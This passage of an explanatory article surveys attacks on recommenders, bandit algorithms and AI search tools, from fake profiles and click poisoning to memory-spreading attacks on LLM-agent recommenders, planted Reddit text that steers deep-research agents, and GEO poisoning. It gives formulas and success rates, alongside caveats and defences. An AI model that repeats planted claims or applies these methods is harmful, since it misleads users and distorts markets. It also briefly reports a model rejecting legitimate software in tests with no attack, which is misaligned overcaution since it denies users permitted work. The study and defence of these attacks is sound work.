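These effects are small. The Books figures are all whole multiples of 1 in 1,050, so 1.14 per cent probably represents 12 recommendation lists and 0.38 per cent only four. For most users, the target ranked far too low to be seen. In a follow-up test on the same data, it reached the top 20 for nearly 1 per cent of the intended audience, but its average position was about 19,670th out of 20,679 items.

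The results also depend on the choice of audience. The Books figures in the table are for a cluster of users with similar tastes. For users drawn at random, IndirectAD scored 0.40 per cent at the higher ratio and 0.01 per cent at the lower one.

Another experiment in the paper, mainly about how easily a platform could spot the fake profiles, is less favourable to IndirectAD. It again used Books, WRMF and random users, but the direct attack scored 0.31 per cent with ten fake users instead of zero, against 0.74 for IndirectAD. With five fake users, the scores were 0.15 and 0.19 per cent, a gap smaller than IndirectAD's variation between runs. The MovieLens results are also hard to interpret, because the score without an attack was 5.36 per cent in one set of runs and 5.82 in the other. The evidence that IndirectAD beats a direct attack is much stronger with 0.1 per cent fake users than with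 0.05 per cent.

### Does an attacker need 1 per cent of users?

Mao and colleagues wanted to test the common belief that an attacker must control at least 1 per cent of a platform's users to make a noticeable difference. On a platform with a million users, 1 per cent is 10,000 accounts, more than most sellers could manage, while 0.05 per cent is 500.

Their results are good evidence against treating 1 per cent as a safe minimum. So is the similarity example, where four fake users suffice whether the platform has a thousand users or a hundred million, because the formula counts only people who have at least one of the items being compared. For that kind of recommender, it makes more sense to base the threshold on the number of genuine buyers the connecting item has than on a fixed percentage of all users.

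The study doesn't show that 500 accounts would work on a real platform with a million users. Its largest data set had about 32,000 users, and Mao and colleagues caution that their results are not direct evidence about large commercial systems. They also didn't test the attack against platforms' anti-abuse systems. A real attacker has to register accounts, sometimes pay for purchases, keep the activity plausible over time, and get past bot and fraud detection. IndirectAD also leaves a trace, because it makes two unrelated products suddenly start appearing together, and a platform can watch for that.

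A hit ratio of 1 per cent could still be worth having. On a site with ten million suitable shoppers, 100,000 people would see the product, though not all of them would click on it, let alone buy it.

### Reviews and customers written by language models

An account that leaves only star ratings can look odd on a site where customers write reviews, and some recommenders also use the review text. According to Yang and colleagues, an earlier attack used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write fake reviews that were repetitive, illogical and often wrong about the product.

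Yang and colleagues' own attack, RAGAN, gives a newer model genuine reviews as examples and then adjusts the style of the model's output. To help improve the fake profiles, a substitute recommender that reads reviews estimates how well each profile promotes the target, and a detector tries to tell the fake profiles from real ones. A single setting controls the trade-off between promotion and concealment. They report that RAGAN does better than earlier attacks at both. Convincing reviews may also sway shoppers who read them, regardless of their effect on the recommender.

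Recommenders may also use a customer's age, gender or occupation. Wang and Du copy these details from real users and generate ratings to match, using a neural network that is not an LLM. They argue that a fake profile without such details is less effective and easier to detect. In *Virus Cascade*, Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) mention an attack called AgentSA, in which LLM agents make up both the fake customers and their reviews. Such tools mainly save the attacker the work of making each account look real, but the attacker still needs the accounts.

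### Recommenders built from LLM agents

Some recent recommenders store information about users and items as text. In AgentCF, an LLM agent represents each user and each item, with a memory written in plain language, such as a note that a user prefers live jazz recordings. After a user's agent makes a choice, the LLM compares it with what the real user did and rewrites the memories of both the user and the item. The item's memory accumulates the reasons people chose it, and the LLM reads them when another user considers the same item.

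A false claim can spread this way. Hao and colleagues ran AgentCF with data from 100 Amazon customers who had bought CDs, and added one artificial user whose memory contained four rare phrases. They removed that user after the first of five rounds. By the end, at least one of the phrases had appeared in the memories of 38 per cent of the other users, compared with 2 per cent in a run without the artificial user. Once a phrase had entered a user's memory, that memory had roughly an 80 per cent chance of containing at least one of the four in any later round.

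Their attack, VirusCascade, exploits this in two ways. It rewrites the target's description around the reasons people like popular products. It also adds fake users, equal in number to 5 per cent of the real ones, who move from popular items to the target through a plausible sequence of purchases. The system itself then spreads the message as it updates its memories. The new descriptions were hard to recognise as manipulation. Twenty volunteers flagged 21.9 per cent of them, against 19.3 per cent of the originals.

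In tests on three recommenders and two data sets, the attack put the target in the top 20 for an average of 38.4 per cent of users, compared with 19.9 per cent for the best competing attack in each test. The attack depended on both the new description and the fake users' planned purchases. On AgentCF with the CD data, its success rate fell from 37.4 per cent to 7.1 per cent without the new description, and to 13.1 per cent when the fake users made random purchases.

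VirusCascade's 38.4 per cent is only about twice the rate expected by chance. Each user's list had 100 candidates, so a random order would put any one of them in the top 20 for a fifth of users. The best competing attacks only matched that chance rate. IndirectAD's target competed with more than 20,000 books, where a random order would give a hit ratio of about 0.1 per cent, so the two attacks' results aren't comparable. Hao and colleagues don't report how often the target reached the top 20 before the attack.

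VirusCascade was less effective when the ratio of fake to real users was lower. With five fake users and 500 real ones, its average on the CD data fell to 12.4 per cent, still about twice that of DrunkAgent, an earlier attack on agents' memories. In a longer test on AgentCF, the effect weakened over 20 rounds but did not disappear.

In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how the design of such a system affects the spread of an attack. They used AgentCF with 100 MovieLens users and, in the main experiments, turned a quarter of the user and item agents into attackers. In one test, the attackers promoted obscure ideas, such as a fringe genre called Letterist cinema, and an LLM judge checked how many of the other agents' memories contained them. The researchers varied the number of films each user considered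 per turn from one to three, and the number of films in the catalogue from 200 down to 50.

The ideas spread quickly at first and then levelled off. They reached more of the films' memories in a smaller catalogue, where films had more users in common, but the effect on users' memories was inconsistent. Letting users consider more films per turn helped most, but not all, of the attacks. A fast start didn't always lead to a high final level, so a short safety test could make the less safe design look safer.

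Hu and colleagues also found that planting a new idea in an item's text worked far better than altering individual words, because the LLM tends to correct odd wording when it summarises a memory but keeps the meaning. The results for VirusCascade fit this pattern, since the competing attacks that made only small edits to the text mostly did badly.

An outsider is unlikely to control a quarter of the agents. Some of Hu and colleagues' attackers could also rewrite an agent's system prompt, which an ordinary seller can't do. Their experiments are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for estimating how much damage a seller could cause. Hu and colleagues also found that newer LLMs were harder to manipulate, possibly because they know more about films and correct false claims as they update the memories. The recommenders that VirusCascade attacked ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from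 2024, so a system built on a current model might resist it better.

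## Fake clicks, likes and follows on live platforms

Fake profiles in an ordinary recommender take effect when the platform next trains its model. Other systems learn from each response as it arrives, so false clicks can change what they show within hours. Many of these systems use a bandit algorithm, which shows items, counts the responses and shows the successful items more often. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler with a row of machines also has to find the best one without losing too much money on the others. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) mentions news articles, advertisements, search results and medical treatments among the things these algorithms help to choose.

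### How fifteen clicks change the order

Suppose a shop has shown two kettles 1,000 times each. The first got 50 clicks and the second got 40, so their click rates are 5.0 and 4.0 per cent, and the shop gives most of its views to the kettle with the higher rate. The second kettle's seller then arranges fifteen fake views that all end in clicks:

(40 + 15) / (1,000 + 15) = 5.4%

The second kettle moves into first place. Eleven fake views would have been enough.

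The lead doesn't last, because real shoppers now see the second kettle more often but still click on it only 4 per cent of the time. After about 425 more real views, its recorded rate falls below 5 per cent and the first kettle returns to the top. To stay ahead, the seller needs about one fake click for every 95 real views, or roughly 10,500 per million.

The seller could instead send the first kettle fake views that don't end in clicks. About 670 of them would lower its click rate to 3.0 per cent. This takes far more effort at the start, but the shop then largely stops showing the first kettle, so few real clicks arrive to raise its rate again. Over a long period, lowering a rival's rate takes less effort than raising the target's.

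### The cost of steering a bandit algorithm

A bandit algorithm has to keep testing items that look poor, in case their early results were bad luck. One common method, epsilon-greedy, occasionally picks an item at random. Another, called UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus to each item's average and picks the item with the highest total:

score = average response + 3σ√(log t / N)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the algorithm has chosen the item, and σ reflects how much responses vary. The bonus shrinks each time the algorithm chooses the item and grows slowly in rounds when it doesn't, so a neglected item eventually gets another try. An attacker who has made a rival item look worse has to prepare for these retries.

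Jun and colleagues analysed an attacker who can alter each response before the algorithm receives it. They proved that the attacker can make either algorithm choose a poor item almost every time, and that the total change needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from 10,000 rounds to 10 million raises the logarithm by only 75 per cent. In a simulation with two items, the attack made epsilon-greedy choose the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. These results depend on lowering the responses to rival items. Raising the target's responses instead requires a change every time it appears, so the total rises in direct proportion to the number of rounds, as it did for the kettle.

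Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, found an attack on UCB that requires less alteration of the rewards than earlier attacks. The total alteration grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and Zuo proved that no attack can do much better. Against epsilon-greedy, the total must grow at least as fast as the logarithm itself, because the algorithm's random picks keep selecting the rival options. UCB is therefore easier to control over a long period.

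Outsiders usually can't change other people's clicks, so *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can only add fake responses, each within the normal range. To promote one option, the attacker waits until the algorithm has chosen each rival option a certain number of times, then adds enough of the lowest possible ratings to pull that rival's average well below the promoted option's. Fake responses become a negligible share of the total as the rounds go on.

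They tested this on UCB with ten films and ratings from MovieLens, trying to promote the least popular film. UCB chose it in 99.68 per cent of a million rounds. A version of the attack that added at most ten fake ratings at a time, with pauses in between, did equally well. When they added the same fake ratings at random times, UCB chose the film in only 0.02 per cent of rounds. The attacker therefore needs to know how often the algorithm has chosen each item, which platforms seldom reveal.

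The platform in this model has no filter for fake responses and no ranking method designed to withstand fake users. Once it stops showing a film, it also gets no more real ratings for it. In a real shop, people can still find a neglected product by searching for it, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a steady supply of genuine responses may push the number of fake responses needed back up to direct proportion. Their proof also requires the lowest possible response to be well below the target's average. A click rate of 4 per cent is already close to zero, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover the kettle example.

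### Unfair treatment that leaves performance unchanged

Most attacks on bandit algorithms worsen the platform's results, which its staff may notice. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes an attack that need not worsen them. A contextual bandit uses information about who is watching, as when a short-video platform chooses a creator for each viewer. Under the paper's fairness rule, one creator may have a higher chance of selection than another only if that kind of viewer actually responds better to the first. The paper's algorithms follow this rule by giving creators equal chances until there is clear evidence that one gets a better response.

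The covert attack works on viewers who like two creators equally. The attacker fakes some early responses so that one creator looks worse, and the algorithm stops showing that creator to those viewers. If 100,000 such viewers arrive afterwards, the other creator gets nearly all of them instead of about 50,000. Total watch time stays the same, so a platform that monitors only watch time has no reason to investigate.

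Zhang and Wang prove that the number of unfair decisions can grow in direct proportion to the number of rounds, while the falsification needed grows only about as fast as a power of the logarithm of that number. The platform's regret, the reward it loses by not always making the best choice, grows at the same order as it would without the attack. They also prove that an attacker with a similarly small budget can cause both unfairness and heavy losses.

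These proofs assume that the attacker knows how well each kind of viewer truly responds to each creator, and sees both the viewer and the algorithm's choice before deciding how to alter the response. A rival creator with a few fake accounts knows much less than this, while an employee with access to the platform's data comes closer. The covert attack also needs two creators who are exactly tied for a whole range of viewers, though a near-tie would probably work almost as well, since favouring the slightly worse creator would barely affect the platform's results.

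The algorithm can be repaired by requiring stronger evidence before it treats creators differently. In the simpler of two versions, it chooses at random for longer at the start. It also widens the margin within which two creators count as tied, by an amount proportional to C/t, where C is the total falsification it must withstand and t is the number of rounds so far. This restores the fairness guarantee, but the loss grows in proportion to C. Zhang and Wang prove that no algorithm with the same guarantee can avoid a loss of that order.

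The platform has to choose C in advance, which is hard without knowing how much fake activity its filters will miss. If C is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it's too high, the platform makes random choices for longer than necessary. In simulations with ten items and 10,000 rounds, the repaired algorithm made far fewer unfair choices than the others and lost less reward. The simulated attack was conspicuous and also damaged performance, so these results provide little evidence about how the algorithm would handle a covert attack.

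### Bought engagement on social media

*New research shows how the AI in online recommendations can be manipulated*, by the security company F-Secure, describes an early simulation of fake engagement using Twitter data. The researchers trained simple collaborative filtering models on records of who had retweeted whom. They then added retweets between selected accounts, retrained the models and checked whether the models recommended a chosen account to a small control group. A very small number of added retweets was enough to produce the recommendation. F-Secure called the results illustrative, because nobody outside the platforms could tell how closely the models resembled the real ones. Twitter later suspended many of the accounts in the data, including some that the experiments had focused on, which suggests that real groups were already using similar methods.

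Click farms sell fake clicks, likes and follows, using large numbers of accounts that workers or software control. TikTok's figures give some idea of how many fake accounts there are. The company removed more than 140 million worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to Pakistan Press Foundation's *TikTok removes over 22 million videos in Pakistan for community guideline breaches*. It acted against 86 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Nepali Times' *TikTok Q1 report*. Corporate Samachar (2026) reported that TikTok was taking more action against fake likes and followers.

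These numbers measure how many fake accounts TikTok caught, but not how many it missed or how much the fakes changed any video's ranking. Some fake accounts are used only to send spam or impersonate people, not to sell likes. The fall from one quarter to the next could mean that people created fewer fake accounts or that TikTok found a smaller share of them. Platforms also look for groups of accounts that act in coordination, and a count of fake accounts doesn't measure how well that works.

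Buying engagement doesn't always work. Shen, Sood and Weitzel bought stars, GitHub's version of likes, for a random set of projects containing new Python packages. The stars had no discernible effect on downloads or other signs of interest from developers. This is good evidence that a higher count alone may not persuade people, at least when they are choosing software. It is weaker evidence about feeds that use likes to select what people see, because there a fake like can matter even if no reader notices the total.

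### The Like Trap

Some people now let AI agents manage their social media accounts, including liking posts. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) shows how an attacker could use an agent's own likes to take over much of its feed. The attacker needs only the user's public biography to write a series of posts that starts close to the user's interests and moves away from them in stages. Because the agent likes the posts itself, the attacker doesn't need fake accounts to like them.

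The researchers used OASIS, a simulated social network, with a simplified version of its scoring formula:

score = similarity to profile × (1 + average similarity to the last five liked posts)

Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to the user's profile and a planted one has 0.70, so the ordinary post ranks higher at first. The agent then likes five earlier posts in the attacker's series, which have a similarity of 0.90 to the planted post and 0.60 to the ordinary one.

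Ordinary post: 0.80 × (1 + 0.60) = 1.28

Planted post: 0.70 × (1 + 0.90) = 1.33

The planted post now ranks higher, and if the agent likes it too, it helps the next stage in the same way. The series can move only so far. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, if ordinary posts need a similarity of 0.80 to reach the feed, the last stage's similarity can't go below about 0.59.

In the main experiment, the researchers added 200 planted posts, 40 for each of five stages, to about 2,000 ordinary ones. They simulated 50 users and tested six LLMs as the agent. In each of 400 rounds, the agent saw ten posts drawn at random from the 100 with the highest scores. Final-stage posts first filled half the feed after an average of 179 to 247 rounds, depending on the model. Between 48 and 68 of the planted posts reached the top 100 only because of the agent's earlier likes. The results were similar when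 the assistant OpenClaw did the liking. The attack worked even on some models that liked the planted posts no more often than ordinary ones.

Final-stage posts filled half the feed only at its peaks. They could make up at most 40 per cent of the feed on average, because the pool of 100 posts contained only 40 of them. The simulation also made the attack easier in some ways. Nobody else posted anything new, and posts left the pool once the agent had liked them, so the supply of good ordinary posts ran down. The researchers had removed the effects of popularity and posting time as well. On a real platform, a planted post would compete with a constant supply of new ones. Xing and colleagues measured only what the agent saw and liked, not the harm to its owner, which would depend on what the later posts contained.

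### Workers and users acting together

People also coordinate their data for purposes they consider fair. Some social media users share screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, so that the algorithm doesn't count their criticism as engagement. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues use this example in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023) and ask how large a group must be to change what a platform's model learns.

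In their simplest case, every member adds the same rare mark to their data and attaches the same label, such as a particular skill. The group succeeds if the model then gives that label to other records with the mark. For a model that learns the data perfectly,

success rate ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ

where α is the group's share of the data and ξ is the share of everyone else's records that already contain the mark. If one in 10,000 ordinary records has it, a group that supplies 0.1 per cent of the data succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time. The group can be small because it only has to outnumber the other people who use the mark.

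Hardt and colleagues used nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers to test whether a group could steer a language model by changing some of the résumés it was trained on. The model tagged each résumé with IT skills. When the group could change both the text and the skill labels, it succeeded with less than 0.5 per cent of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When it could change only the text, and only in résumés that already had the target skill, it needed about 10 per cent of those résumés, or 1 to 5 per cent of all the data, depending on the skill. Even then, the model added the skill to its list of tags but didn't consistently rank it first. Both methods worked better when the model was trained for longer, so a platform that uses longer training to improve its model may also make it easier to steer.

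Organising even a small group takes work, and people who stay out may still benefit. Hardt and colleagues show that joining makes sense for an individual only once the group is large enough that the benefits of membership outweigh the drawbacks. Someone may therefore have to pay for the early organising, and an outside sponsor could have aims of its own.

Hardt and colleagues don't regard collective action as an attack, since members are pursuing legitimate interests that differ from the platform's. That is easier to accept when the goal is to teach a model to ignore a sensitive demographic detail, which the paper includes a method for. In the résumé experiment, though, success meant that the model assigned a skill to anyone whose résumé had the mark, whether or not they had it. An employer relying on those tags would be misled, and freelancers who had the skill could lose work to people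 who didn't.

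## Manipulated search results and AI answers

Recommender systems learn mostly from their users' behaviour, but search engines rank pages that anyone can publish, so a manipulator can influence the results by writing or altering a page. Manipulators usually used to aim for a place near the top of a list of links. AI search tools now read the pages and write an answer, so a false claim can reach people who never open the page it came from.

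### Links, keywords and cloaking

Search engines use a page's wording to work out what it is about, and treat links from other sites as a sign that people find it worth reading. Unit 42's *Bots, Bread and the Battle for the Web* gives the example of a baker who writes about bread and earns links from local sites. Her site rises to the top of nearby searches, until spam sites push it far down the results.

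PageRank, Google's original algorithm, turns those links into a score:

score = (1 − d) / N + d × Σ (score of linking page / number of links on that page)

Here N is the number of pages on the web and d is usually 0.85. The average score is 1/N. A page that nobody links to still gets 0.15/N, and a link farm exploits that minimum. If someone sets up 100 such pages and links each of them only to a target page, the target's score is (0.15 + 0.85 × 100 × 0.15) / N, or 12.9/N, which is almost 13 times the average. If the target links back to all 100 pages and to nothing else, its score rises to about 46 times the average.

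A single link from a high-scoring page can replace much of a link farm. A page with 100 times the average score and ten outgoing links passes 8.5/N to each page it links to, as much as 67 farm pages would. Spammers therefore also buy links on respected sites or leave them in comments. Search engines have long discounted links that look bought or automatic, so these figures apply to the original formula, not to Google today.

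For the text, a common formula called BM25 adds up a contribution from each query word that appears on the page. With typical settings and a page of average length, the contribution is

weight of the word × 2.2f / (f + 1.2)

where f is the number of times the word appears, and rarer words have higher weights. One appearance earns 1.00 times the weight, five earn 1.77 and fifty earn only 2.15. Repeating a word soon stops helping, but each further query word on the page brings a full contribution of its own. Keyword stuffing, the excessive use of keywords to improve a page's ranking, therefore gains more from covering many likely queries than from repeating one. Google told The Tyee's *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026) that it had already cracked down on the practice.

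Pages stuffed with keywords read badly, so spammers hide the extra words from people. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) traces the white-on-white text that some job applicants now use in résumés to the search spam of 25 years ago. Other spammers put the words in metadata that browsers don't display. Cloaking goes further by sending a search engine's crawler (the program that collects pages) a different page from the one people get. In an example from I Love SEO's *spam in the age of ai search*, Google receives text full of keywords while human visitors see advertisements for an illegal pharmacy.

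Search engines now catch most traditional search spam. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) cites research in which the retrieval stage of AI search filtered out 98.2 per cent of it, though tactics aimed at LLMs still got through.

### Ranking by meaning

Word matching can miss a page about kettles that "switch off by themselves" when someone searches for "automatic shut-off". Neural ranking avoids this by using a neural network to turn the query and each page into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, and the score is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

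similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

In a simplified example, each vector has two numbers, and a page's vector is the average of its sentences' vectors. The query is (1, 0). A page has nine sentences, each with the vector (0.6, 0.8), so its similarity to the query is 0.60. The page's owner adds one sentence that restates the query and has the vector (1, 0). The average becomes (0.64, 0.72), and the similarity rises to 0.66, which puts the page ahead of a rival that scores 0.65. Adding the same sentence to a passage of two of the original sentences would raise the similarity from 0.60 to 0.81. Real networks combine words in more complicated ways, but many systems split pages into short passages before comparing them with the query, which gives a short addition more influence.

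An attacker who has the ranking model, or a similar one, can use a program to try out words and keep those that make the text more similar to the query. The result is often close to gibberish, and a filter for improbable text can catch it. Such a filter fails against fluent promotional text. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) compared snippets containing planted text written by an LLM with ordinary posts and found that the snippets with planted text were slightly more fluent, so the filter would have removed real people's posts first.

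Vector search doesn't offer much protection against keyword stuffing either. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, planted pages in a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. Pages that repeated the query's main words in the title and opening sentence reached the top ten for every query under BM25. Under latent semantic analysis, an older vector method that doesn't use a neural network, they reached it for 98 per cent of queries. The collection contained no other spam to compete with them, and the test didn't include a modern neural ranker.

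### How planted text gets into an AI answer

An AI search tool turns the user's question into one or more queries and sends them to a search engine. It then scores the results and gives the highest-scoring passages to an LLM, which writes an answer with citations. Some tools give the LLM whole pages, while others give it only the short snippets shown under each search result. A manipulator can get text to the LLM without access to the tool, by publishing a page or commenting on someone else's.

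In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed that manipulating AI answers can take little work. In an account quoted by Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, he spent 20 minutes writing a page that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. The Tyee lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews among the tools affected. Nobody else had written about the subject, so the tools had no other source. Planted pages can also displace real ones. *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, by the security company Netcraft, describes an AI search that recommended a fake shop when asked for the official website of Kohl's, an American department store.

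A planted page can fail at several points. The search may not return it, the AI tool may not cite it, or the LLM may cite it but reject its claim. Researchers measure success at different points, so success rates from different studies are rarely comparable.

### A made-up concept in ten AI search tools

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested the whole process on live tools. They first put 120 questions to ten AI search tools and recorded 17,211 citations. Some tools relied heavily on a few sites. Baidu's Wenxin, for example, took 70.8 per cent of its citations from 20 sites. Many of the most-cited sites let anyone post. The researchers tried 22 publishing platforms and found that 15 had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting.

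In April 2026 they published articles on nine of these platforms about a concept and a product they had made up, and an opinion on a widely discussed subject. Each article contained markers, distinctive phrases or figures that would show up if a tool reused the text. Over the next seven days, the tools cited a planted article in 17.5 per cent of 1,004 responses and repeated a marker in 7.5 per cent.

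Eight of the ten tools cited the made-up concept within the week. The table covers only responses from the day a tool first cited an article about the concept, so the rates are higher than those for the full week.

| Tool | Responses | Cited a planted article | Repeated a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
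| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |
| Qwen | – | Never | – |
| DeepSeek | – | Never | – |

The other two topics mostly failed, as *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) also noted in October. Only three tools cited the opinion articles, and three cited the product articles. Even after a tool had begun citing them, markers appeared in just 3 of 85 responses about the opinion and 4 of 85 about the product. Existing discussion probably crowded out the opinion. The product was as new to the web as the concept, but the questions were about which product to buy, so real products could compete. Liu and colleagues caution that they can't isolate a single cause because the topics differed in several ways.

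The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including foods, places and products, and nine appeared in at least one tool's answers. The tools cited a planted post in 32.4 per cent of 2,100 responses and repeated a marker in 28.8 per cent.

The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In each of five matched comparisons, one article on a site that the tools often cited appeared before a similar article on a site they seldom or never cited. The best of the seldom-cited sites needed 20 posts to appear at all, and 40 posts on the researchers' own WordPress site produced no citation within a week. The manipulator benefits from a site's existing standing, as with the single good link in PageRank. Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, was still citing articles about the made-up concept four days after they were deleted.

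Companies already sell this service as generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing and placing content so that AI tools retrieve and cite it. Much of it is ordinary marketing. Liu and colleagues paid one vendor $14 to promote an imaging technique they had invented, and the vendor put 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its markers. A single purchase can't show how often such services work, but it shows that a buyer needs little money and no skill.

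In China, a consumer-rights exposé on 15 March 2026 reported that AI platforms had recommended a fictional smart wristband. Three months later, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that the trade in manipulating AI answers was still running and that the exposé had made more people aware of it. Sellers had switched to blander descriptions such as "source management". Their customers included many smaller brands that couldn't afford advertising on the big platforms, and makers of high-margin health products.

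### Thirteen words on a Reddit page

Deep-research agents are AI tools that run many searches on a question and write a long report with sources. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech found that these searches often return the same few pages, so running many of them may not protect an agent from a single bad page. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. Pages the public can write on, such as Reddit threads, made up 17 to 23 per cent of what three open-source agents retrieved.

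The researchers tested 176 questions on 11 topics. For each agent and topic, they picked the publicly editable page that came up most often and added about 13 words promoting something invented. Their software made this change to the search result on its way to the agent, and only if the real search had returned that page. They posted nothing online. In one example, a sentence added to a Reddit result about food in Austin led an agent called Co-STORM to recommend a Mexican restaurant that doesn't exist.

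| Agent | Altered page returned | Invention named, all reports | Invention named, when page returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The widely quoted range of 38 to 51 per cent comes from the last column. Truelogic's *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge* applied that range to all sessions, but the correct range for all sessions is 22 to 37 per cent.

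Results varied widely by topic. The attack failed on weight-loss supplements because no search returned an altered page. On muscle supplements, only OmniThink retrieved one, and it neither cited the page nor named the invented product. When the agent had received the altered page, invented cryptocurrencies appeared in 0 to 30 per cent of reports, and invented alternatives to the American Automobile Association appeared in 45 to 100 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unknown roadside-assistance service fits naturally into a discussion of alternatives, while an unknown cryptocurrency arouses more suspicion.

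The main test favoured the attacker. A typical snippet has about 25 words, so the 13 added words made up a third of what the agent read from that page, and a real commenter can't choose what a search engine puts in the snippet. In a second test, the agents therefore received full Reddit threads, with about 130 words added at the end of up to three of them. The invention still appeared in 18 to 31 per cent of all reports, though the planted text was at most 4 per cent of what the agents retrieved.

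Other features of the set-up make a real attack's success hard to predict. The researchers chose their target pages from records of the agents' own searches, whereas an outsider would have to guess the pages by running similar searches. Moderators had no chance to delete the text. All three agents used GPT-4o mini, and a stronger model might reject more of the claims. On the other hand, the researchers put the text at the end of each thread, where an agent is most likely to cut it off.

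Zhang and colleagues didn't test the attack on commercial agents, because that would have meant posting false claims on the live web, which they considered unethical. Instead, they counted the agents' citations for the same questions. Publicly editable pages made up 12.1 per cent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of the 748 (0.4 per cent) from OpenAI's agent. An attack through Reddit therefore seems much less likely to work on OpenAI's agent, though an agent can also use pages it doesn't cite.

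After a draft of the paper circulated, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements realised they were already facing planted posts and changed their practices. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 supplement questions adapted from such communities. Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10 per cent of its reports. Reddit responded to the research by pointing to its long-running work against spam, bots and coordinated campaigns. Antipov (2026) reports in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* that Reddit may ask the owners of suspicious accounts to confirm that they are human.

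### When the model repeats the claim

In June 2026 several security news sites reported on "GEO poisoning", the use of GEO to spread false information, based on research by the company Lasso Security. Lasso researcher Eliya Saban explained the experiment in CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026). The team built an ordinary-looking health website that falsely claimed science supports colloidal silver, a suspension of silver particles, as a treatment. The site contained no hidden text and no instructions to the AI. The team then tried 17 ways of making the claim look more credible, such as adding statistics or expert-style references, and five combinations of them.

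Four of the five models tested promoted the claim under at least one technique. The best single technique succeeded in 92 per cent of runs on one model, and a combination of two reached 98 per cent. These are the highest results, not averages. Another AI model judged which answers counted as promotion. According to *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026), Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4o mini were the most susceptible, while Grok and Claude Haiku were more resistant. Every model received the same pages, including ten legitimate sources, so the differences came from how the models used them. Models sometimes repeated the claim without citing the website, leaving users no source to check.

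In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with 13 models and 44 requests for advice on health, money, law and consumer technology. They replaced up to three of the top search results with fabricated ones promoting a particular product or service, then checked whether the answer recommended it. Gemini 3 Flash recommended it in 31.4 per cent of attacks, GPT-5.4-mini in 0.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The average was 13.4 per cent.

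The type of fabrication made a large difference:

| Fabricated material | Average success |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the AI | 0.3% |
| False snippet on a neutral page | 1.2% |
| Hidden false facts | 2.4% |
| One source posing as an institution | 14.2% |
| Three apparently independent sources that agree | 24.8% |
| Three sources that cite one another | 37.2% |

Adding more distinct sources raised the success rate, but repeating the same source did not, and a source's position among the results made little difference. Lasso's team likewise found that models amplified the silver claim when a few other sites seemed to confirm it. Liu and colleagues found that 20 posts on one site drew about five times as many citations as a single post, but this result is not directly comparable because they counted citations, not recommendations, and used a different invented topic for each number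 of posts. A manipulator who wants a recommendation would probably do better with three sites that appear unrelated than with 20 posts on one site.

Both experiments start with the planted page already among the results. In practice, the page has to rank first, and Liu and colleagues' difficulties with their WordPress site suggest that an unknown website often won't. The success rates are therefore closer to the risk that a false page will fool an AI tool once it has ranked than to the risk that any given false page will do so.

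Resistance to manipulation can also lead models to reject legitimate software. Chen and colleagues asked some models about add-ons for AI agents, where accepting a recommendation means installing software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a real agent framework, in 8 of 10 tests that contained no attack. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and accepted fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 tests with three agreeing sources.

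### Filtering spam before the model reads it

Zhou and colleagues designed SearchInject to remove suspicious pages before they reach the LLM, whereas some other defences separate instructions from data inside the model. The filter gives each search result a risk score:

risk = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

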